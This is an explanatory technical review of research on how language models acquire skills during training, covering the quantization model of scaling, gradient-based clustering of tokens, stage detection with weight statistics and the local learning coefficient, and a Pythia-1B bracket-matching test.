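"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" borrows two terms from genetics to explain why predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes while some improve at only one. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if it depends on several. Predicting "Paris" after "The capital of France is" might be polygenic. A model could first learn that a place name should follow, raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.1% to 2%, and later learn that Paris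 is the capital, raising it to 90%. The loss would fall from 6.9 to 3.9 and then to 0.1.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reproduces such a curve in a setting where the correct decomposition is known. In one experiment, a network learned 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 only when both parities were 1. A network that computes neither parity can reach a loss of 0.81 bits at best. One that computes only the private parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but must guess when it is 1, so its best average loss is 0.5 bits. The loss on one of the tasks plateaued near 0.5 bits, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity.

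For real text, though, calling a loss curve "monogenic" or "polygenic" is an interpretation that doesn't test the theory, because no curve could contradict it. A single sharp drop would count as one quantum, two drops as two, and a gradual decline as many small ones. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could come from differences between runs, like those Zhao's team later found in transformers trained on addition.

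### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

The clustering method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), puts each token in exactly one group. It therefore treats every token as monogenic, an assumption that "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls "likely unrealistic". Kangaslahti and colleagues later addressed this with POLCA, which can place one token in several groups.

QDG treats similar gradients as a sign that the model used the same internal module for both predictions. The method has five steps:

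1. Choose a set of tokens, each with the text before it.
2. For each token i, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The team used the attention heads and the second block in each layer. They left out the input and output tables, whose gradients may reflect which tokens are involved more than how the model predicts them.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts: ĝᵢ = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖.
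4. Compute the angular similarity of every pair: sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(ĝᵢ·ĝⱼ)/π.
5. Give the table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, along with the number of clusters wanted.

For example, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. Both have a similarity of 0.5 with (0, 0, 5), which involves a different parameter. Gradients that point in opposite directions have a similarity of 0.

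Spectral clustering treats the examples as a network in which similar examples have stronger links, and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the similarities, which give each example a short list of coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups the examples by those coordinates. It assigns each example to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of the examples assigned to it, and repeats.

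The main run used the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside the token tables, and 10,000 tokens from the Pile. The team chose tokens on which the loss was below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that if the model can't predict a token, there is no mechanism to find. They also expected tokens with very low loss to be monogenic more often. This choice limits the method to what a small model already does well, and leaves out the tokens that make up most of the average loss.

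They also excluded tokens that completed a three-token sequence already present in the text. A model can predict these tokens by induction, and they are common enough to crowd out other skills. Early experiments also suggested that QDG had trouble grouping them together. This difficulty is a serious weakness because induction is the best-documented case of a skill that language models acquire suddenly.

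The method requires a lot of computation even for a small model. The gradients contain about 190 billion numbers in total, and there are about 50 million pairs to compare. This took a few hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each gradient would be more than 300 times as long for the 6.4-billion-parameter model, and using ten times as many tokens would create a hundred times as many pairs.

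### Reading the clusters

The main run produced 400 clusters, with 25 tokens each on average. Michaud and colleagues read through them and found that "many, though not all" showed some coherent behaviour. One of the more abstract clusters contained numbers that continued a sequence, such as the next item in a numbered list. The tokens in this cluster differed but followed the same rule.

Most clusters consisted of predictions of the same token, but the team found that the examples in a cluster usually had something else in common too. They saw a similar pattern in a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", another contained predictions of commas after phrases such as "One day", and a third contained predictions of opening quotation marks. A more interesting cluster contained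 predictions of different nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

The method itself tends to group examples with the same correct token. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, where such examples have similar error signals. Leaving out the output table's own gradients removes only part of this effect. The method may therefore group two commas that the model predicted for different reasons, and separate two uses of one skill because the answers differ. This could also be why QDG struggled with induction, which copies a different token each time. In a stricter test, readers would judge both the clusters and groups based only on the predicted token, without knowing which was which.

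*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) groups text using variants of QDG on the same small Pythia model, comparing activations, gradients or both. For each cluster, it then searches for the features that contributed to the model's predictions and assembles them into a circuit. It does this for thousands of clusters without choosing the behaviours in advance, and recovers features involved in induction and in continuing sequences, which earlier researchers had studied with hand-picked examples.

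Some clusters whose examples seemed to show one skill turned out to combine several mechanisms. In one, the model continued sequences, for instance predicting 4 after text containing "A3" and then another "A". It used general features for counting up, along with narrower ones that recognised the repeated "A" and copied information from the 3. In another cluster, where the model predicted "to", one feature responded to words that can take an infinitive, and another to the objects of verbs and prepositions. The paper calls evaluating the clusters and circuits an important open problem.

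*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) states that the results of quanta discovery often don't correspond to interpretable skills, a more pessimistic assessment of the original clusters than Michaud's team gave. Both assessments depend on what a reader counts as a skill rather than a coincidence.

### Do the cluster sizes follow a power law?

Michaud and colleagues used cluster sizes to test the quantization model without having to name the clusters. Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequency of the kth quantum should be proportional to k^−1.083. To check this, they sorted the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line. The curve changed with the number of clusters chosen, so they plotted curves for many choices and measured the slope of their shared outer edge. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope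 was about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08.

The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with very different theories. An error of 0.2 either way gives slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the size of a model would cut the excess loss by 3% at the low end of that range and by 26% at the high end.

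They also applied QDG to a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. Gradients from the same subtask were visibly more alike than gradients from different ones, but the measured slope was only about −1.1. If the method flattened Pythia's slope by the same amount, the true value would be about −1.5, well away from the prediction. In a simulation with artificial gradients, however, the measured slope followed the true one, with errors of around 0.2.

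Researchers have since tested the theory's scaling law directly. In 2026, Michaud derived a formula for loss that depends on model size N and the number of unique training tokens U together:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where E, A, B and α are constants to fit. The widely used Chinchilla law adds separate terms for size and data, so extra data helps small and large models equally. In the quanta version, a small model gains less from extra data because it has no room for more skills.

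In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on models trained repeatedly on the same limited text. They trained models of five sizes (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on four amounts of text (100 million to 400 million tokens). The benefit of extra data did grow with model size. They also proposed an extension, SoftQ, which adds a constant controlling how sharply the limit on learning switches from model size to data. The errors below are typical differences between predicted and actual loss. For the last column, the team fitted each law without the models trained on the most text, then predicted their loss.

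| Law | Constants fitted | Error on all 20 models | Error on the 5 held-out models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The quanta law had less than half the error of Chinchilla's law, with one fewer constant. This is better evidence for the formula than the cluster sizes were, but it doesn't show that models learn in indivisible pieces. Xu and colleagues note that Merrill and colleagues obtained the same scaling behaviour in 2026 with a separate theory, based on what models can express.

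### Skills that depend on each other

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably discreteness, the idea that everything a model learns comes in all-or-nothing pieces. They also doubted that quanta are independent, and suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic. They called QDG "neither very principled nor scalable". Gradient Atoms, a later method, responds to these doubts by decomposing gradients from fine-tuning instead of putting each in one cluster. Other later work responds by replacing quanta with "modes", patterns in the data distribution.

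Even in multitask sparse parity, the subtasks share one network, so learning one could interfere with learning another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why they behave almost independently. When subtask frequencies follow a power law, the parameters useful for common subtasks change much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network learns the subtasks largely one at a time. The explanation applies to skills that don't build on each other, and the paper presents part of it as speculation.

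In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied a case in which one subtask builds on others. Four simple subtasks each ask for the parity of four bits, and a composite task asks for the parity of all 16. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. When the data contained only the composite task, none of 40 did. Frequency alone would predict the opposite, since composite examples made up a fifth of the first dataset and all of the second. The networks trained on all five tasks probably learned the four small parities first and then combined them. The researchers warn that the task is fairly contrived and that the effect may be weaker on real data.

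They also found that skills don't always have their own part of the network. They trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family's composite task. With a little further training, the networks could often recover some performance on the other family's composite task, though this varied between runs. If unrelated skills share neurons, their gradients may overlap, which would make gradient similarity a less reliable sign of a shared skill.

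*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* builds dependence into the theory. The time needed to learn a quantum q is roughly

T ∝ κ/p,

where p is its demand, the share of examples that need it, and κ is its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A network that has to compute x⁸ may find it difficult to learn directly but much easier once it can square numbers, because squaring three times gives the answer. In the original theory, only p determines the order.

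In an experiment with 64 separate parity tasks of equal difficulty, networks tended to learn the more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A second experiment used simple "parent" tasks and "child" tasks that built on them. The networks learned the parents first when child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, but when child examples were five times as common, they learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents. The mix of data can therefore change both which skills a network learns from the same tasks and the order in which it learns them.

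### Recovering quanta from a training run

The same paper introduces a discovery method that uses the history of training as well as gradients. The team trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, using 300 examples. For each predicted word e and each interval t between checkpoints, they estimated how much the training update helped that prediction:

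P(e, t) ≈ Λₜ ⟨gradient for e, gradient for the whole training set⟩,

where Λₜ is the total of the learning rates in that interval. They did this separately for each layer, then approximated the resulting table as a sum of quanta:

P(e, t) ≈ Σ a_q(e) ρ_q(t).

Here a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e uses quantum q and 0 otherwise, and ρ_q(t) describes when the network learned that quantum. A prediction can use several quanta, so the method doesn't assume that examples are monogenic. The algorithm adds quanta one at a time until the next would explain less than a chosen share of the table's variation. With a threshold of 3%, the team obtained 13 quanta. The network learned three of them almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and most of the rest between about 250 and 1,500 steps. A finer analysis gave 22, so the number of quanta still depends on a setting.

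To check whether the 13 quanta captured what the transformer did, the team built a smaller model around them and trained it to imitate the transformer. The smaller model had 36% as many parameters and chose the same next word 85% of the time when both received the correct preceding words. The team introduced human categories to describe the smaller model's parts. They listed properties, such as the output word and its position, and chose the one or two that best matched each part. On new examples, 23 of the 39 small components that produced the smaller model's output matched their descriptions well, scoring above 0.7 out of 1.

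The parts associated with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were only weakly active. The original transformer also made its largest errors on these numbers, so the decomposition pointed to a real gap in what it had learned. But number naming follows a short, known procedure, which made the quanta unusually easy to recognise. The team have not yet tested the method on natural language, and write that this will require checking whether different runs produce the same quanta.

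## Dividing a training run into stages

Besides clustering examples by their gradients, researchers have tried to divide the training run into stages. They track a summary of the whole model and look for points where the summary's behaviour changes. A stage is a stretch of training during which the summary behaves uniformly. If the boundaries between stages mark the moments when a model acquires something new, researchers could use them to decide where to look without first choosing a skill to test. The main summaries so far are simple statistics of the weights and a measure of how tightly the data constrain the parameters.

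### Maps of training from weight statistics

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, reduced each checkpoint to 14 numbers computed from the network's weights and biases. Nine describe how the weights and biases are distributed, such as their mean, variance and L2 norm, which measures the distance of the weights from zero. The other five describe what the layers can do to their inputs, such as the most a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The team trained networks on each task with 40 random seeds and rescaled each statistic within a run so that tasks and runs were comparable.

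They then fitted a hidden Markov model to all the runs of a task together. This kind of statistical model treats a process as moving among a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own typical values for the 14 statistics, with some scatter, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. To choose the number of states, the team held out a fifth of the runs and minimised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on them:

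BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of fitted constants, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data. Extra states usually raise the likelihood, but they also add constants, which the first term penalises. The result is a map of training, with the states as points and the observed moves between them as arrows.

For modular addition, the task behind the grokking experiments, the map branched. All the runs started in the same state, where they memorised the training data, and reached low loss in another. Some went there directly, while others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. The L2 norm dropped by about 1.7 standard deviations when the direct runs left the first state, and by either 0.6 or 2.1 when the slower runs did.

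Hu and colleagues call such an extra state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it converge later. To check the second condition, they used linear regression to predict a run's convergence time (when accuracy on unseen examples first passed a threshold) from the share of its checkpoints spent in each state.

The map was very different for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. All 40 training runs of an 18-layer image classifier went through the same five states in the same order, and the weights simply became larger and more spread out.

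The team then showed that the difference came from the training setup rather than the tasks. They trained the image classifier without batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range, or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The map now forked at the start. Runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and those on the slow branch after about 7,300. For modular addition, they instead added layer normalisation and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The transformer learned about 30 times faster, and all the runs followed one path.

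| Setup | States | Map | Variation in convergence time explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | 6 | Branching | 98% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | Single path | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | Single path | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Branching | 91% |

The high figures for the branching maps are weaker evidence than they appear, because part of the relationship is automatic. A run that converges late has to spend more of its checkpoints in the states before convergence. The regression also uses the whole run, and the team say it isn't a forecast.

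The maps sometimes show differences that don't appear in the loss. Hu and colleagues also mapped five public BERT runs, which split into two groups early in training. In one group the average weight rose and then fell, and in the other it did the reverse. The loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five runs. Nobody yet knows whether the two groups learned different skills.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

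van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same method to language models. They took five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained nine more copies of each with different starting weights and differently ordered data. With the originals, this made 50 runs. They used five states for every size, a number close to the best by BIC throughout.

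In 48 of the runs, the model moved through the five states in order. The two exceptions were both runs of 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs with spikes in the loss and unusually poor final scores. Both entered the third state too early, never reached the fourth in the normal way, and later fell back to earlier states. They deviated well before their benchmark scores dropped.

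Van der Wal and colleagues could not use this as an early warning, because they needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final score reliably. At 410 million parameters, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores, but two very bad runs out of ten account for much of that variation. At the four smaller sizes, it explained between 3% and 75%. With only ten runs and five states, a regression would explain about 44% of the variation in pure noise on average.

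The boundaries also came too late to match the best-known changes in what the models can do:

| Parameters | First boundary (step) | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |

Earlier research by Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads and several other mechanisms form in Pythia between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, so only the first boundary could correspond to any of them. In the smallest model, the boundaries are 33,000 to 36,000 steps apart, roughly as expected if the method were cutting a gradual drift into equal pieces. Van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether any boundary is linked to a particular mechanism. They point out that comparing runs may not settle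 the question, because the early boundaries fall at very similar steps in every run, and that researchers may have to intervene during training.

### The local learning coefficient

Weight statistics change whenever the weights do, even if the model's predictions stay the same. The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends instead on how the loss responds to changes in the weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

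Take a trained model whose parameters sit at a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region. The LLC, written λ, is the rate at which it does:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve a small error. In a model with d parameters that the data fully pin down, λ is d/2. Any freedom to change the parameters without affecting the loss makes it smaller.

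Two small examples show how this works. In the first, the loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only the sum. The loss is below ε wherever u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. This region is a straight strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

In the second, the loss is u⁴, with a single parameter. It is below ε wherever u lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The table compares them with u² + v², where the data pin down both parameters:

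| Loss | Region with loss below ε | Size at ε = 0.01 | Size at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u² + v² | Disc | Area 0.031 | Area 0.00031 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Strip | Width 0.14 | Width 0.014 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | Interval | Length 0.63 | Length 0.20 | 1/4 |

The last example also shows that the LLC can distinguish cases that the Hessian cannot. The second derivative of u⁴ is zero at the minimum, as it would be if u had no effect. But u contributes 1/4 to the LLC, while a parameter with no effect contributes 0.

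### Estimating it by random sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when the parameters move around at random near their trained values w*. They draw parameter settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n examples. The first term favours settings with low loss, and β controls how strongly. The second keeps the draws close to the trained parameters, and γ controls how closely. The estimate is

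λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

The toy examples show why this works. Suppose the loss is ½μu² and the second term is weak enough to ignore. The draws then follow a bell curve, and their average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the curvature μ. A larger μ makes the loss rise faster but also keeps the draws closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel. If the loss is u⁴ instead, the same calculation gives 1/4.

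To get the draws, the team use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step computes the gradient g of the loss on a small batch and then updates the parameters:

new w = w − (η/2)·[nβ·g + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance η,

where η sets the size of the step. The gradient pushes the parameters towards low loss, the second term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise makes them explore. After an initial settling period, the team average the loss over the remaining steps.

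Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps, because these are among the few networks whose true coefficient is known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For other networks, the true values are unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. Researchers who study training must also apply the estimator at checkpoints that aren't at a minimum, where, strictly speaking, the definition doesn't hold.

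### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off. The idea comes from a result about Bayesian statistics, in which the data gradually shift belief from one region of parameter space to another. The preferred region is roughly the one that minimises

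n × loss + λ ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. Bayesian inference favors the first, simpler solution up to about 43,000 examples, then switches abruptly to the second, because its lower loss outweighs its extra complexity. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy that motivated their method.

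Their main model was a language transformer with two layers of attention heads, about 3 million parameters and no other blocks. The LLC curve divided its training into five stages. The team then measured many aspects of the model's behaviour and structure to find out what had changed in each:

| Steps | Changes found |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses position in the text; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
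| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form; the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a regression task. Each input was a series of number pairs generated by a linear rule, which the model had to work out. It first learned to ignore the pairs and always answer zero, the best guess without context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the pairs. During the next two stages, the LLC fell, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, though it kept improving on typical ones. The team again found no significant change in the fifth stage.

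Runs with other seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression task, the team also tried Hessian statistics, but these did not show the boundaries as clearly.

These results support the idea that the LLC responds to real changes in a model, but they don't establish the causation that "drives" in the title suggests. They show that the LLC and the model change at about the same time, and Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work. The team also knew a good deal about what to look for. They chose the architecture because earlier researchers had studied induction heads in it, and every measurement they used to interpret the stages was top-down. They used the LLC curve to find when each stage occurred, but relied on existing human knowledge to name it.

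### Essential dynamics

Hoogland's team used a second probe, essential dynamics. They recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint and used principal component analysis to reduce this record to a path in a few dimensions, which preserved about 70% of the variation. Olsson's team had earlier plotted losses in the same way.

The team looked for places where the path turned sharply. At each point on the path, they fitted the circle that best matched the local curve. When the model circles a fixed pattern of outputs for a while, the centres of these circles bunch together and trace a sharp point. The pattern at that point is a list of predictions, so researchers can read it. The team found two such patterns in the language model. One corresponded to finishing a word and predicting that the next token would start with a space, and the other to induction.

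Reading a capability from the path is closer to bottom-up discovery than testing for induction heads would be. But the path's curves can be misleading, because a random walk produces similar ones after principal component analysis. The team therefore counted a sharp point only if it appeared at the same time and place in several views of the path. They thought the method was at an early stage and needed many more checks.

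### From a boundary to a capability

A stage boundary narrows down when something changed. A researcher with 154 checkpoints who doesn't yet know what changed can compare the few on either side of the boundary instead of examining them all.

Dividing a training run into stages doesn't identify the examples on which the model improved, and there may be several unrelated kinds. In the second stage, the language model learned to use position and common three- and four-token sequences. The attention heads that would later perform induction also began to work together during that stage, thousands of steps before induction appeared in the model's behaviour. A capability can therefore begin to form in one stage and become visible in a later one.

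A model can also learn something without producing a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to create separate plateaus. Learning to carry digits would probably produce no boundary, for the same reason that it would barely change the average loss. Some boundaries also mark losses of ability, as the regression model's trouble with large inputs shows.

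### One head at a time

The LLC can also help locate a change within the network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of two-layer transformer. To compute what they call the weight-refined coefficient, they let the sampler change only the weights of a single attention head, which gave a separate curve for each head. For the data-refined coefficient, they measured the loss on a different set of texts from the one used in training.

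The heads' curves started out alike and gradually separated. The team used k-means to group the heads by their curves, and the groups matched the types it had identified by studying what each head did: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current one, induction heads and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps in it, such as an opening quotation mark and its closing one. Most heads that had memorised many multigrams had high coefficients, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, had low ones.

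The model had two induction heads with nearly identical coefficients at the end of training. When Wang and colleagues measured the coefficients on computer code from GitHub instead, one head's was much higher. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then switched off each head in turn and read the examples where the model's predictions worsened most. As predicted, more of these examples involved punctuation and special characters for the head that scored higher on code. Grouping the heads had needed no labels, but this step depended on a human category, the source of the text.

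The team combined the two refinements to look for a circuit that nobody had described before. A single head can predict some three-token multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to cooperate. If so, the model might first store simple multigrams in individual heads and later displace them. To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer, which cannot coordinate heads across layers, and used its predictions as data for measuring the two-layer model. Early in training, the coefficients on this simpler data resembled those on ordinary text, as expected. Based on this result and support from other interpretability methods, they concluded that the two-layer model contains a multigram circuit that spans both layers.

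This is the best example so far of an LLC study leading to something new, but the model was very small and the result came only after the researchers had formed a specific hypothesis. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, because the true values are unknown, but they expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly.

### A test on Pythia-1B

Researchers rarely know independently which components of a large language model carry out a given skill, so they can't easily check whether the LLC finds the right ones. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) set up such a check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They examined all 144 components of Pythia-1B (eight attention heads and one other block in each of its 16 layers) at all 154 public checkpoints.

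The skill was matching brackets. Given a string such as "( [ ] (", the model must predict ")" as the next closing bracket, because the most recent bracket still open is round. A simple program can solve the task by keeping a stack of open brackets, adding each new one to the top and removing it when it closes. Researchers can compute the correct contents of the stack at every position, so they know what to look for inside the model.

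Pythia-1B has only partly learned to match brackets. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 60% of the positions where one came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

They first identified a circuit without using any geometry. They switched off each component in turn, then started from a damaged model and restored components until it had recovered 80% of its ability to prefer the right bracket. They then used further tests to assign 26 components to five steps: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading which type of bracket is needed, converting it into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. To check this account, they removed the part of the activations that represented the stack. Accuracy on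 new strings fell from 61% to 15%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

Next they measured how tightly the task constrained each component. They changed its parameters slightly in random directions and recorded how far the model's predictions moved from those of the unaltered checkpoint. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this distance, which avoids one of the usual objections to using the LLC during training. They also accepted only changes that largely preserved the predictions; for example, accuracy could shift by at most 2 percentage points.

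Within those limits, the loss was almost perfectly described by its curvature. In the smaller perturbations, higher-order effects accounted for about 0.04% of the rise. The LLC estimate then reduces to a formula:

estimate = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature along direction i, r is the typical size of the changes, and τ is how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If τr² is 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.495, and one with curvature 0.000001 contributes 0.005. The estimate therefore counts roughly half a point for each direction that the task constrains.

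In a model of this size, the number of directions constrained by the data depends on how sensitive the measurement is. The count never settled at a fixed value. Raising τr² from 10,000 to a million increased it about sixteenfold, because there was no clear gap between constrained and unconstrained directions.

### Does the geometry follow the circuit?

Ji and colleagues compared these measurements with the effect of switching each component off. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and the switching-off effects ranked the 144 components in broadly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. When they measured the changes in weights on a different scale, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56, so the strength of the agreement depends partly on the choice of scale.

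To study when a skill develops, the team compared neighbouring checkpoints. Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which sums the curvature over all directions. They correlated changes in the trace with changes in the effect of switching each component off, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Across the 144 components, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of the correlations were positive.

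Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Replacing each component's own switching-off effect with the median effect over all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Using the effect of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. The correlation was also only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components than for the rest, 0.56 against 0.49. A rise in a component's Fisher trace is therefore a sign that the whole model is changing, and only a weak sign that that component is becoming important.

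Two other measures were more specific:

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | With the median effect of all components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The count is poorly suited to finding a circuit as it forms, because it tracked the effect of components outside the circuit (0.47) much better than that of the circuit's own components (0.09). According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count.

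The last measure predicts the effect of switching a component off very well, but the two are closely related. The measure records how the predictions respond when the component's output grows or shrinks slightly, and switching the component off shrinks that output to zero. The measure is a useful substitute for switching components off because it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing output. Its success provides little evidence about whether the LLC can detect capabilities.

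A component's geometry can also change because other parts of the network change. The Fisher trace rose late in training for most components. The team combined parts of different checkpoints and traced this rise to earlier layers, which had changed the components' inputs. The changes in the components' own weights would have lowered the trace by themselves.

Redundant components were another problem. The eight heads in the first layer have overlapping functions, so removing any one has little effect, but removing all eight has a large effect. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Measuring components one at a time would miss the importance of such a group.

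All these results come from one model and one artificial task. Within those limits the test is careful, and the correlations for 33 components were nearly the same on a fresh set of strings.

### When the sampler moves too far

Ji and colleagues had to restrict their random changes because SGLD, the standard sampler, did not stay near the trained model. The reason is the noise. Each step adds noise of variance η to every weight, so after 160 steps with η at 0.000025, a weight has typically wandered by

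√(160 × 0.000025) ≈ 0.063.

The weights of Pythia-1B are even smaller than that. With the settings the team first used, the sampler moved weights by a median of 4.8 times their typical size. When it changed the whole model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about the same as if the model gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability.

They repeated the test with the standard software's recommended settings, on five single components and the whole model at four checkpoints. The weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size, and none of the 48 sampling runs ended in the region where predictions were preserved. With the smaller of two step sizes, the loss usually fell below its starting value because the sampler was in effect training the model on the test strings. This made the estimated LLC negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

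A stronger pull towards the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. To hold the sampler close enough, the team needed a γ of about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the gradient, and the draws no longer depend on the loss. The team instead generated small changes directly and discarded any that altered the predictions too much.

The finding casts doubt on whether SGLD estimates measure the LLC in large models. Researchers have applied such estimates to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and susceptibilities, a related method for grouping text, use the same kind of sampling. The team tested only Pythia-1B, so the finding doesn't show that the estimates for Hoogland's 3-million-parameter model have the same fault.

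An estimate may still be useful even if the sampler has drifted away from its starting point. Ji and colleagues trained a probe in Pythia-1B to read how far back the most recent open bracket was, which the model learns during training. The probe's accuracy correlated with the SGLD estimates (a median correlation of 0.46 after adjustments), while none of the local measures tracked it. From one checkpoint to the next, however, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates tracked the slow growth of this ability but didn't show when it improved.

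## POLCA: splitting each example's loss by direction

Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) groups examples, as Michaud's gradient clustering does, but uses the history of training instead of one finished model. It follows each example through training and divides the change in its loss among a set of directions in parameter space. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024) introduced the method on arithmetic in the workshop paper *Loss in the Crowd* and later extended it to English text.

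If learning different skills moves the parameters in different directions, splitting the loss by direction can separate the skills within a polygenic example, as well as unrelated skills that the model learns at the same time. Clustering the exact loss curves of individual examples would be simpler, but it can't separate skills in either case.

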